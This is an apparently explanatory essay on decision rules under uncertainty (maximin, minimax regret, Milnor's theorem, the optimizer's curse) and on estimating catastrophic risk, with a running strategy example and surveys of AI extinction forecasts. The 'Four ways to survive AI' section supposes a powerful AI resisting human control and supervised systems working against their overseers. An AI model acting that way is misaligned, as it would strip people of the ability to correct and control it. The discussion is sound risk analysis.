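Suppose the society adds a fourth state, X, in which every strategy scores 0. Under most of the rules, adding X does not change the decision, as one might expect, because the choice of strategy makes no difference in X. Every strategy has zero regret in X, so the largest regrets do not change. The averages fall to 42.5, 40 and 20 but keep their order. The probabilities of success also keep their order, because every strategy fails in X.

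Maximin, however, now ties all three strategies, because each has a worst score of 0. Under Hurwicz's rule, the ratings become 100α, 80α and 30α, so *Go now* wins for any α above zero. A chooser with α at 10% would switch from *Stop* to *Go now* because of a disaster that neither strategy can prevent.

Bostrom uses this kind of case to distinguish maxipok from maximin. People can never completely rule out an existential catastrophe. A vacuum phase transition, a change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything in its path, might arrive from space at any moment. Maximin would therefore recommend doing whatever is best if the end is near, so "we ought all to start partying as if there were no tomorrow".

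The running example reproduces this result if we add a strategy called *Celebrate*, which spends everything on immediate pleasure and scores 5 in every state, including X. Maximin selects *Celebrate* because its worst score is 5, while every other strategy has a worst score of 0. But *Stop* scores 15 to 25 points more than *Celebrate* in each of the three states where survival is possible, and only 5 points less in X, where everyone is doomed.

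A defender of maximin could break ties by comparing the second-worst scores, then the third-worst, and so on. That would restore *Stop* as the choice in the original example with X added, but it doesn't help against *Celebrate*, because there is no tie.

A better reply is that the list of states should contain only serious possibilities, and a vacuum phase transition isn't one. Dominitz and Manski think that much of what people mean by intelligence is the ability to draw up a realistic list. A chooser whose list is too short is relying on knowledge that nobody has, while one whose list is too long is throwing away credible information, which they call nihilism. They admit, though, that a word like "realistic" only moves the vagueness somewhere else. And anyone who leaves out the vacuum phase transition presumably does so because it is so unlikely, so they have already made a judgment of probability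 in applying a supposedly probability-free rule.

Bostrom's argument therefore rules out applying maximin to every conceivable state, but not to a short list of credible ones. Whether the shorter list makes maximin useful depends on the transition. If there is a real possibility that a rival will introduce a technology that nobody can make safe, state X belongs on the list, and maximin gives no useful guidance.

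Leaving out a state can do just as much damage. Suppose the society in the example never thinks of the rival and lists only E and M. *Prepare first* then dominates *Stop* and wins under maximin, equal weights and minimax regret. It also wins under Hurwicz's rule unless α is above 7/9. This broad agreement would come entirely from the missing state, though it would look very reassuring.

### When worst-case reasoning makes sense

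In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi gave a well-known counterexample to maximin. Someone living in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash. Maximin recommends the dull job, however small the chance of a crash.

Harsanyi was attacking the theory of justice of the philosopher John Rawls, who had never recommended maximin for choices like the traveller's. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what position they would hold in it. He argued that maximin suits a choice with three unusual features: the people choosing have no trustworthy estimates of the probabilities, they care little about gaining more than the minimum that the cautious option secures, and the other options have outcomes they could hardly accept. The traveller's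 choice has only the last feature, since crash rates are well known and a better job is worth a good deal.

In politics, worst-case reasoning is usually called the precautionary principle, which has mild and strong versions. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Strong versions forbid an activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong versions are paralysing, because every option usually carries risks. Banning a new technology may itself cause deaths, so the principle would forbid the ban as well.

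Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) answers this by applying the principle only where Rawls's conditions hold. Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate change, also requires the outcomes considered to be realistic. Sunstein too accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can estimate. Under it, a decision-maker compares the worst case of each option, including regulating, and chooses the option that avoids the worst of these, provided the cost is not excessive.

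This position is much stronger than plain maximin because it does not require people to give up large gains to avoid a slightly worse worst case. It also explains why caution can be rational even when nobody can say how likely the disaster is, if people give up little they care about by being cautious and the alternative might kill them.

The society in the example doesn't meet all of Rawls's conditions. Its probabilities are unknown, and *Go now* has an outcome that nobody could accept. But *Stop* secures only 20 points, and a society that regards anything below 50 as failure cares about getting more than 20. The case for *Stop* would be good if it scored 45 in every state and people found 45 perfectly tolerable. But they could then set the success threshold at 45, which would make *Stop* a guaranteed success. Maximising the probability of success would then recommend it too, whatever the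 probabilities were. So Rawls's conditions hold only when some strategy has a tolerable outcome in every state.

A few real transitions come close to meeting these conditions. When governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the refrigerants and propellants that were destroying the ozone layer, substitutes were within reach at a moderate cost, and losing the ozone layer would have been intolerable. The conditions aren't met when staying put is itself dangerous, because the cautious option then doesn't guarantee a tolerable outcome. So when people disagree about whether to apply the precautionary principle to a new technology, they often disagree about how dangerous the world already is without it and how much they would lose by forgoing it.

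### Regret as distance from the best choice

Charles Manski has defended minimax regret since 2004 as a rule for choosing medical treatments and public policies. He and Dominitz argue that a strategy's largest regret measures the furthest it can fall short of the best available choice in any state. Minimizing that regret limits how much worse a chooser who doesn't know the true state can do than a fully informed one.

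An invented survey illustrates the difference from maximin. In the sample, 30% answer yes, 50% answer no and 20% don't reply. The true share of people who would say yes could therefore be anywhere from 30% to 50%, and a larger survey with the same non-response rate would not narrow the range. Suppose a forecaster must predict a random person's answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) with a single number, *p*, and the penalty is the squared error. If the true share is *m*, the average penalty is *m*(1 − *m*) + (*p* − *m*)². The first term is the same whatever the forecast, because people differ, so the regret is the second term.

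Minimax regret selects the middle of the range, 40%, which is never more than ten points from the true share. Maximin selects 50%. People's answers are hardest to predict when the true share is 50%, so the penalty is highest in that state, and maximin chooses the best option for it even though most of the penalty is unavoidable. State X determined maximin's choice in the same way in the running example. Minimax regret ignores the part of a loss that nobody could have prevented, which is an advantage for a society facing background risks it cannot remove.

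According to Dominitz and Manski, decision theory treats Bayesian averaging (weighting the states by subjective probabilities), maximin and minimax regret as reasonable ways to decide, and doesn't rank any of them as more intelligent than the others. They therefore don't conclude that everyone should use the same one.

Toby Ord is more critical of planning by regret. In *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, a 2026 interview for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he discusses people who avoid long projects because AI might transform the world before the projects pay off. A book takes about five years to have its effect, and if transformative AI arrived while the publisher was printing it, the author would bitterly regret the wasted time. Ord thinks fear of feeling "like a chump" is a bad guide, and that people should look at expected value. He puts the chance of transformative AI within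 five years at about 20%, which reduces a long project's expected value by only about a fifth. Some long projects could do ten times as much good as the short-term alternative.

This criticism is right about how regret feels, but it doesn't apply to Savage's rule. Suppose the book is worth 10 units if AI arrives late and nothing if it arrives early, while a short project is worth 1 unit either way. With Ord's 20% chance of early arrival, the expected values are 8 and 1. The book's largest regret is 1 unit, from passing up the short project when AI arrives early. The short project's largest regret is 9 units, from passing up the book when AI arrives late. The book is therefore the better choice under minimax regret as well. The people Ord has in mind consider only the regret of being overtaken and overlook that of having attempted too little.

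The formal rule, minimax regret, goes wrong in the opposite direction. It would still recommend the book if the chance of early AI were 95%, even though the book's expected value would then be only half a unit. Anyone who trusts a figure like Ord's 20%, even roughly, has information that the rule ignores.

### How an option nobody takes can change the choice

Another weakness of regret is that it depends on which options are on the list. Suppose an adviser in the running example proposes a fourth strategy, *Attack*, which destroys the rival's project by force. It scores 100 in state R, where it removes the danger, and 0 in E and M, where it starts a pointless war.

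The best score in R is now 100 instead of 70, so every other strategy has 30 points more regret there. The largest regret is now 90 for *Prepare first*, 80 for *Stop* and 100 for *Attack*. It is still 70 for *Go now*, because that regret occurs in M. The minimax regret choice therefore switches from *Prepare first* to *Go now*, even though nobody wants to attack and the other strategies' scores have not changed.

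An adviser who preferred *Go now* could exploit this by making a wild proposal and letting the society reject it. Comparing the strategies two at a time doesn't help either. Between *Prepare first* and *Go now*, the rule selects *Prepare first*, whose largest regret is 60 against 70. Between *Go now* and *Attack*, it selects *Go now*, with 30 against 100. But between *Attack* and *Prepare first*, it selects *Attack*, with 80 against 90. These choices form a cycle, so the society's final choice would depend on which pair it considered first.

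One possible defence is that the society learns from the new option, *Attack*, how much better things could have gone in state R, and a measure of missed opportunities ought to reflect that. This seems fair as an account of what people would feel afterwards, but it is a much weaker reason for choosing *Go now* over *Prepare first*, since *Attack* doesn't change what either would lead to.

The problem is smaller when the list already contains the best response to each state. A new option then cannot increase the regret of the others, because it cannot beat the best score in any state. In practice people rarely have such a list. Dominitz and Manski mention research in marketing and behavioural economics which suggests that people may choose from a "consideration set", a limited selection of the available options. Governments planning for an unfamiliar technology probably do the same.

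### Milnor's theorem

No rule avoids all of these faults. In *Games Against Nature* (1954), the mathematician John Milnor listed axioms, or demands that a rule might reasonably meet, and proved that no rule can meet them all.

Some of the demands are hardly controversial. A rule should rank all the strategies in a consistent order, rank one strategy above another if it does better in every state, and not depend on the names or order of the states. All four rules meet these demands, but each fails at least one of the following ones.

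| Demand | Rules that break it | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a strategy doesn't change the order of the others | Minimax regret | Adding *Attack* moves the choice from *Prepare first* to *Go now* |
| Listing the same state twice changes nothing | Equal weights | Splitting M in two moves the choice from *Go now* to *Prepare first* |
| Adding the same amount to every score in one state changes nothing | Maximin and Hurwicz's rule | Adding 30 to every score in R moves maximin's choice from *Stop* to *Prepare first* |

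The second row matters a lot in practice because there is rarely one correct way to divide up the future. Someone could split M into two states, "needs ten years of preparation" and "needs twenty years", with the same scores in both. *Go now* would then average 42.5 and *Prepare first* 57.5, so describing one possibility in more detail would reverse the society's decision.

Hurwicz's rule also violates the requirement that hedging between two equally good strategies by tossing a coin should not be worse than choosing either one. Suppose there are three states, and one strategy scores 100 in the first state and 0 elsewhere, while another scores 100 in the second and 0 elsewhere. The rule rates both at 100α. Tossing a coin between them gives average scores of 50, 50 and 0 in the three states, which the rule rates at only 50α.

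Comparing three strategies shows why the demands conflict. If strategy A scores 10 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, and B does the reverse, they must tie, because the two states differ only in name. Listing state 1 twice changes nothing, so they must still tie when A scores 10, 10, 0 and B scores 0, 0, 10. A third strategy, C, scores 0, 10, 10. This is A with the first and last states swapped, so C ties with A and therefore with B. But C differs from B only in the middle state, where it scores 10 more, so a gain of 10 in that state must be worth nothing. Because the states are interchangeable, the same is true of every state, and a strategy that scores 10 everywhere ties with one that scores 0 everywhere. That contradicts the demand that a strategy which does better in every state should win.

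These demands cannot all be met, and people disagree about which to give up. Milnor showed that equal weighting is the only rule that meets the uncontroversial demands and is unaffected by added strategies and by common gains. Anyone who keeps all of those demands must therefore accept a rule that is sensitive to duplicated states. The alternative is to stop treating states as interchangeable and let some count for more than others. Splitting M would then do no harm, because its two halves would share M's original weight. But such weights are in effect probabilities, so the theorem can be used to argue that a chooser should not try to do without probabilities, though it doesn't show how to find the right ones.

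### A test on climate policy

Economists study climate policy with integrated assessment models, which combine a simplified climate with a simplified economy. The models differ on basic matters, such as how much damage warming does. For example, Martin Weitzman thought the damage formula in DICE, a widely used model, gave implausibly low damage at high temperatures, and he suggested changing it so that 6°C of warming would halve economic output (Cai 2025, *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*).

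Rennels, Errickson and colleagues applied minimax regret to this disagreement in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (July 2026). They combined five projections of population, growth and emissions with two climate models, two versions of the cost of cutting emissions and five estimates of damage. They treated each of the 100 resulting model structures as a possible state of the world. Within each structure, they used ordinary probabilities to average over uncertain quantities, but they assigned no probabilities to the structures themselves.

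For each structure, they computed the path of emissions cuts that would be best if that structure were true, which gave 100 candidate policies. They then tested every candidate in every structure (10,000 combinations) and recorded how far its result fell short of the best policy's result for that structure.

The candidate with the smallest maximum regret cuts carbon dioxide emissions to zero in 2050 and then removes carbon from the air. About 80% of the candidates reach zero only after 2050, and 30% only after 2100. Across all 10,000 combinations, peak warming averages 2.6°C above pre-industrial levels and ranges from 1.8°C to 5°C. Under the minimax-regret policy it averages 2.2°C and never exceeds 2.6°C. (Each of these temperatures is itself an average over the uncertain quantities within a structure, so the real extremes could be higher.)

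The rule favours fast cuts because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes, on average, four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little. For the largest regrets, the ratio is about fifteen. Most of the very large regrets come from a single damage estimate, in which warming permanently slows economic growth instead of only reducing output in the year it occurs. They are larger still when a high-emissions future coincides with high damages.

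Rennels and colleagues also gave all 100 structures equal weight and searched for the policy with the best average result. That policy reaches zero emissions nearly thirty years later than the one chosen to avoid regret, and they attribute the gap to the change of rule.

Another of their results makes this explanation doubtful. The candidate with the lowest average regret also reaches zero in 2050. Ranking by average regret is the same as ranking by average score, because the best scores from which regret is measured are the same for every strategy. (In the running example, the average regrets are 23.3 for *Go now*, 26.7 for *Prepare first* and 53.3 for *Stop*, which is the order of their average scores.) This candidate is therefore the best of the 100 under equal weights, yet it reaches zero decades before the policy found by searching directly for the best average. Since the two policies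 have the same aim, the difference presumably comes from the search, which was limited to 100 candidates in one case and much freer in the other, so it is hard to say how much of the thirty years is due to regret.

The design does avoid the trouble with unchosen options, because the candidates include the best policy for each structure, so adding another could not raise any policy's regret. But a compromise policy that is not ideal for any structure might have a smaller maximum regret than any of the 100 candidates, and the study would have missed it.

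Equal weighting gives one earlier analysis 40% of the weight here, because two of the five damage estimates are versions of it. This is a real case of Milnor's duplicated-state problem. Minimax regret avoids this problem, but only because it counts every structure on the list fully, however doubtful. The estimate in which warming slows growth produces such extreme figures over several centuries that Rennels and colleagues had to cap them, limiting a country's gains from warming to five times its normal output.

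The study covers damages much more thoroughly than the costs of cutting emissions. Its two versions of those costs come from the same model and differ in whether large-scale carbon removal becomes possible after 2050 or only after 2100. Rennels and colleagues acknowledge this gap and attribute it to a shortage of suitable cost models. The recommendation depends on cutting too slowly causing more regret than cutting too fast. If rapid cuts could be far more expensive than either version allows, cutting too fast would cause more regret than the study shows, and the rule might select a slower policy.

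## Estimating a strategy's chance of success

A new kind of transition has no past cases to count, so people usually estimate a strategy's chance of success by breaking the question into smaller ones they know more about. They list the conditions the strategy needs, estimate the chance of each, and combine the estimates.

The probabilities used in the running example (50% for E, 30% for M and 20% for R) could have come from such a list. R requires a rival that can build the technology, is willing to launch it first, and is not stopped by a treaty. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the rival can build it, a 50% chance that it would be willing to launch first if it could, and an 80% chance that no treaty would stop it if it were both able and willing. Multiplying these gives 20% for R. If the technology is easy to make safe in 62.5% of the remaining cases, E gets 50% and M gets 30%. The inputs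 are still guesses, but an expert on the rival's laboratories can criticise the estimate of its ability, and a diplomat can criticise the estimate about treaties, which is harder to do with a single figure of 20%.

### Conditions and routes

A route is a set of conditions that would together be enough for success. The chance that a route works is

*P*(*C*₁) × *P*(*C*₂ | *C*₁) × *P*(*C*₃ | *C*₁, *C*₂) × …

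where the upright line means "given". Each condition gets the probability it would have if all the earlier ones held. With five independent conditions at 0.8 each, the route works with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. So a plan can be more likely to fail than to succeed even though every step in it will probably go well.

A strategy with more than one route to success fails only if every route fails. If a second route is independent of the first and also has a 0.33 chance of success, the strategy's chance of success is 1 − (1 − 0.33)², or about 0.55.

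Dependence can change both figures a lot. If one circumstance determined all five conditions, they would hold or fail together, and the route would work with probability 0.8. If no two conditions ever failed together, the five 20% chances of failure would add up to 100%, and the route would never work. The chance that at least one of two routes works could be anywhere from 0.33, if the second works only when the first does, to 0.66, if they never both work.

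Real cases tend to lie between these extremes because conditions share causes. Suppose a society's institutions are equally likely to be good or bad. Each condition holds with probability 0.95 if the institutions are good and 0.65 if they are bad, so its overall probability is still 0.8.

| | Independent conditions | Conditions that depend on institutions |
|---|---:|---:|
| One route | 33% | 44% |
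| Two routes | 55% | 58% |

The shared cause makes each route more likely to work, because the conditions it needs tend to be met together. But it makes the second route less useful as a backup, because the two routes also tend to fail together. The second route adds 14 percentage points to the chance of success, compared with 22 if all the conditions were independent. An analyst who allowed for dependence within each route but treated the routes as independent of each other would get 69%, which is much too high.

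### Mistakes in the list

An analyst who overlooks a way a strategy could succeed will underestimate its chances. Such ways are easy to miss because people often improvise when a plan goes wrong, and nobody can list improvisations in advance.

Splitting the conditions too finely has the same effect. Suppose a condition has a probability of 0.8, and an analyst divides it into four parts. Each part then needs a probability of about 0.95, given that the earlier ones hold. If the analyst cautiously puts 0.9 on each, the product falls to 0.66. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver named six stages at which Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican presidential nomination could fail. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination, though one result can't refute a 2% forecast. The later chances should probably have been well above 50%, because a candidate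 who had survived four of the stages would have been much stronger than the one who started.

Overlooking a condition has the opposite effect. *Probing the Improbable*, a paper by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg on mistakes in risk estimates, gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. The designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. Although they were experts who knew the stakes, their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. The explosion reached 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

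There is no general rule about which kind of mistake is larger. An analyst can partly check the estimate by listing routes to failure and estimating the chance of failure separately. The two estimates should add up to 100%. If they add up to 70%, the analyst has probably missed some routes to success or failure.

### Four ways to survive AI

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use this method in *AI Survival Stories* to estimate the chance that AI destroys humanity over the next few thousand years. They count near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy as destruction, but not a world in which AI governs and people still run their own lives. They describe four "survival stories".

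In the first, which they call technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity. They doubt this will happen, because AI has improved quickly and attracts a great deal of money and talent. Even AI systems with roughly human abilities might be dangerous enough if millions of them were in charge of weapons and large parts of the economy.

Cultural plateau is a lasting ban on the research. Governments would have to agree to it even though each gains by continuing the research. Cappelen and colleagues think a serious accident might lead them to agree, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. They concede that no such lesson has yet shaped a technology for a thousand years.

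In the alignment story, very powerful AI exists but has no goal that would lead it to destroy humanity. A system indifferent to people would meet this condition, but it could still come into conflict with them over scarce resources or resist their attempts to control it. If it left people alone, companies would go back to work on a system they could use.

In the last story, oversight, people reliably detect and disable any system whose goal is to destroy them. The main difficulty is that small chances of failure add up over thousands of years. Developers may also respond to a safe system by building a more powerful one.

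Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Cappelen and colleagues therefore multiply four chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier stories have already failed. They work through several imagined people:

| Imagined estimator | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
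| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on how likely each story is to fail. The chance of destruction is the product of four such probabilities, so they differ on it by a factor of 9⁴, or 6,561. People who disagree only moderately about each story can therefore reach very different estimates of the overall risk.

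Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5%. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance, then alignment or oversight must have at least a 75% chance of working in the remaining cases to keep the total risk under 5%. The arithmetic is right and makes the strong optimist's position look hard to defend. But the inputs are illustrative numbers chosen after an informal review of the difficulties, and the 5% figure is sensitive to them.

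The estimate is also sensitive to missing survival stories. Cappelen and colleagues try to fit some odd cases, such as several hostile AI systems holding each other in check, under the existing headings, but they allow that someone could add a category for other stories. If the moderate optimist added one and gave it a 50% chance, the total would fall from 6.25% to about 3%. They see no obvious reason why such additions would vindicate the strong optimist, which seems fair, but one of this size would be enough to undermine the claim of "at least 5%".

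Dependence, by contrast, raises the estimated risk. The figure for oversight has to be its chance of success after alignment has failed, when the supervised systems may be working against their supervisors. If the moderate optimist's 50% is oversight's chance of success with AI in general, and the chance is only 20% after alignment has failed, the risk rises to 10%.

Cappelen and colleagues chose to list ways to survive partly because this shifts the burden of proof onto people who dismiss the danger. It also means that any way to survive that they missed is counted as destruction. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which they cite as a similar calculation, instead lists conditions for a catastrophe, so any other route to disaster is counted as safety. Carlsmith originally put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5% and later raised it to more than 10%.

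A more basic problem for choosing a strategy is that the total risk depends on what people do. Cappelen and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the chance of destruction given a particular safety strategy may be the more relevant number. One strategy can also change several factors at once. In their example, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. Suppose, using invented numbers, that preventing accidents raises the moderate optimist's chance for oversight from 50% to 60% but lowers the chance of a ban from 50% to 35%. The risk then rises from 6.25% to 6.5%, so improving one factor doesn't guarantee a lower total. Preventing accidents may still be worthwhile, since accidents are bad in themselves and many would never lead to a ban.

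### When the argument itself is wrong

The argument behind an estimate may be mistaken, as with the safety assessment of the Large Hadron Collider, and *Probing the Improbable* gives a formula that allows for this. Let *D* be the disaster and *F* the possibility that the argument is flawed, with ¬*F* meaning that it is sound. Then

*P*(*D*) = *P*(*D* | ¬*F*) × *P*(¬*F*) + *P*(*D* | *F*) × *P*(*F*).

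A safety report gives only *P*(*D* | ¬*F*), the chance of disaster if its reasoning is right. Suppose that chance is one in a billion, but the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the chance of disaster if the argument is wrong is 1%. The possibility of error then adds 0.01 × 0.001 to the risk, which brings the total to about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the reported figure.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake is not especially pessimistic. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Longer arguments are also more likely to contain an error. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, took about thirty steps to conclude that the risk from one exotic kind of matter was below two in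 a billion a year. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, there would be a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere.

That analysis did contain a flaw, because it relied on the survival of the Earth and other bodies under bombardment by cosmic rays. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however dangerous the universe is. When they corrected for this, they got an even lower risk, below one in a trillion a year. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the formula needs both the chance of a flaw and *P*(*D* | *F*), which is the number people know least about.

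When the estimated risk is moderate, a mistake in the model could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. But a risk of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a lot of room to rise. Doubts about a model therefore weaken claims that a strategy is almost certain to succeed more than they weaken other claims. The survival-story figures show this. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the four-story model is badly wrong, and a 20% chance of destruction if it is. The strong optimist's risk rises from 0.01% to about 1%, a hundredfold increase, while the pessimist's falls only from 66% to 63%.

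If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is only one in a million. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider used this approach for microscopic black holes. Physicists argued that such black holes would quickly decay, and separately that if they were stable and dangerous, cosmic rays would already have produced enough of them to destroy dense stars that astronomers can still see. In practice, two arguments about the same transition often share some assumptions, so the chance that both are wrong is higher than multiplying the two probabilities would give.

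### Why the top-ranked strategy disappoints

If an analyst estimates every strategy's chance of success without bias and picks the strategy with the highest estimate, that estimate will still tend to be too high. A strategy can rank first because it is good or because the analyst happened to overrate it, and choosing the top one selects for both. James Smith and Robert Winkler described this effect in 2006 and called it the optimiser's curse.

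Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. The winner, meaning the strategy with the highest estimate, has an estimate at least as high as the truly best strategy's and a true value no higher. The winner's estimate therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best strategy's estimate exceeds its own. Because the estimates are unbiased, the best strategy's overestimate is zero on average. The winner's average overestimate is therefore at least zero, and it is above zero whenever errors can change which strategy ranks first.

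The average overestimate of the winner's score grows with the number of strategies. If the strategies are all equally good and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, it is 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three strategies, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. In the running example, *Go now* had an average score of 64 and *Prepare first* 63. If the errors in these scores had a standard deviation of 10 points and the three strategies were equally good, the winner's score would be 8.5 points too high on average, so a one-point lead means very little.

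The curse weakens when the strategies really differ, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. In Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), they fixed an error in their simulation. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22. (It is a neat illustration of the previous point that a paper about overestimates contained a mistake that made the problem look too small.)

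The curse is weaker when the analyst overrates every strategy by the same amount, which leaves the ranking unchanged, and stronger when errors favour one strategy at the expense of another. In the running example, anyone who puts the chance of M too low and the chance of R too high makes the second kind of error, overrating *Go now* and underrating *Prepare first*.

Smith and Winkler's correction is to pull each estimate towards what one would have expected before doing the analysis. In the simplest version, with bell curves and independent errors,

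corrected estimate = α × (estimate) + (1 − α) × (prior expectation),

where α = 1 / (1 + (*s*/τ)²). Here *s* is the typical size of the error and τ is how widely the true values of such strategies vary. If the error is half as large as the variation, α is 0.8. If it is twice as large, α is 0.2 and most of the estimate is thrown away.

When all the strategies have the same prior expectation and the same α, the correction lowers the winner's estimate but leaves it in first place. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, stresses that the problem is then with the forecast, not the choice. But the correction can change the choice when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose strategies typically score 40, give or take 10 points, and the typical error is 5 points for *Prepare first* and 20 for *Go now*. The correction lowers *Prepare first* from 63 to 58.4 and *Go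 now* from 64 to 44.8, which puts *Prepare first* clearly ahead.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal (2026), in *The best cause will disappoint you*, tested this with simulated charities. Half had well-grounded estimates and half had speculative ones with errors four times as large, but the two groups were equally good on average. Without the correction, the best-looking speculative charity looked better than the best-looking well-grounded one in 93% of runs, and choosing it was wrong in about 70% of runs. With the correction, the choice was right in about 75% of runs.

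titotal set *s* and τ in those simulations, and so knew their values. A reader commenting on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post about the correction, asked where the prior expectation should come from. There is no good answer for a transition that has happened once or never, and a badly chosen prior can introduce a larger error than the one it removes. *Valuing Winners* (2026) found that the best correction depends on whether the decision-maker wants to avoid picking the wrong option or to know how good the chosen one is. A rough correction is probably enough for a society that only wants to rank its strategies, but a society that will go ahead only if the chance of success is above, say, 90% needs to be much more careful, because the estimate for the top-ranked strategy is the one most likely to be inflated.

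### What forecasters believe and how accurate they are

The other common approach is to ask people directly for the overall probability. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the chance that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

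Other groups give very different figures. The audience at the Harvard event studied in that paper gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the discussion began, but people who attend such an event are not a random sample. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit on existential security, most of them prominent in the field, gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. This figure also partly reflects who attended, because people who think the risk is high are more likely to work on it.

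The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was better designed for comparing groups. It brought together 169 people, including experts on particular risks and "superforecasters" with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They had incentives to forecast accurately and to persuade each other. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert still put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe short of extinction, the figures were 20% and 9%.

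Median estimates hide most of the disagreement among forecasters. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ran from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Some of the spread arises because people find it hard to express small probabilities. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median answer for human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people gave a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million when they gave odds in the form "1 in X". Wording also affects experts' answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that AI researchers' median dates for two similar-sounding milestones, machines that can do human work and the full automation of labour, were more than 69 years apart.

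Evidence on accuracy is still limited. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had done equally well overall. This gives no reason to prefer either the experts' 6% or the superforecasters' 1%. Both groups did poorly on AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given about a 2% chance and experts about 9%.

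Experts have also disagreed widely about what AI will be able to do. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a famous set of hard math problems) by 2040, while another quarter gave it a chance of about 30% or less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that experts and superforecasters had both raised their expectations of AI's impact within nine months.

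People who underestimate how fast AI improves do not necessarily underestimate how dangerous it is. Faster progress leaves less time for safety work, but someone can expect rapid progress and still think alignment will be easy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* proposes to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-term risks, as questions about 2030 are settled. That would still be indirect evidence, because nobody can have a track record of predicting human extinction.

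*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not rely on these forecasts at all. That is a reasonable objection to treating 5% as a measurement, but a less convincing reason to ignore probability altogether. A government that sets the forecasts aside still has to decide how seriously to take the risk, and it will use a rough estimate to do so, even if it never writes one down.

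The surveys are also limited as a guide to choosing between strategies because they ask how likely disaster is without specifying what people do about it. Two researchers may both answer 10% but disagree completely about the remedy, if one thinks most of the danger comes from hurrying and the other thinks it comes from letting a less careful rival get there first. The society in the running example would learn more by asking each researcher for two probabilities of disaster, one under *Go now* and one under *Prepare first*.

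## Ranking strategies when the probabilities are not known exactly

When experts give different probabilities, a society can keep every probability distribution that the evidence doesn't rule out and compare the strategies under each one, rather than picking one expert or averaging all their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes such a set as a committee whose members each hold one exact opinion.

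Suppose the society in the running example can agree on only two things: the probability of E is between 0.2 and 0.8, and M is at least twice as likely as R. (The earlier figures of 50%, 30% and 20% are outside this set, because they make M only one and a half times as likely as R.)

### Comparing strategies under each distribution

*Go now* succeeds in E and R, so its probability of success is between 0.20 and 0.87. *Prepare first* succeeds in E and M, so its probability is between 0.73 and 1. Although these ranges overlap, the four most extreme distributions in the set show that *Go now* is never more likely to succeed than *Prepare first*.

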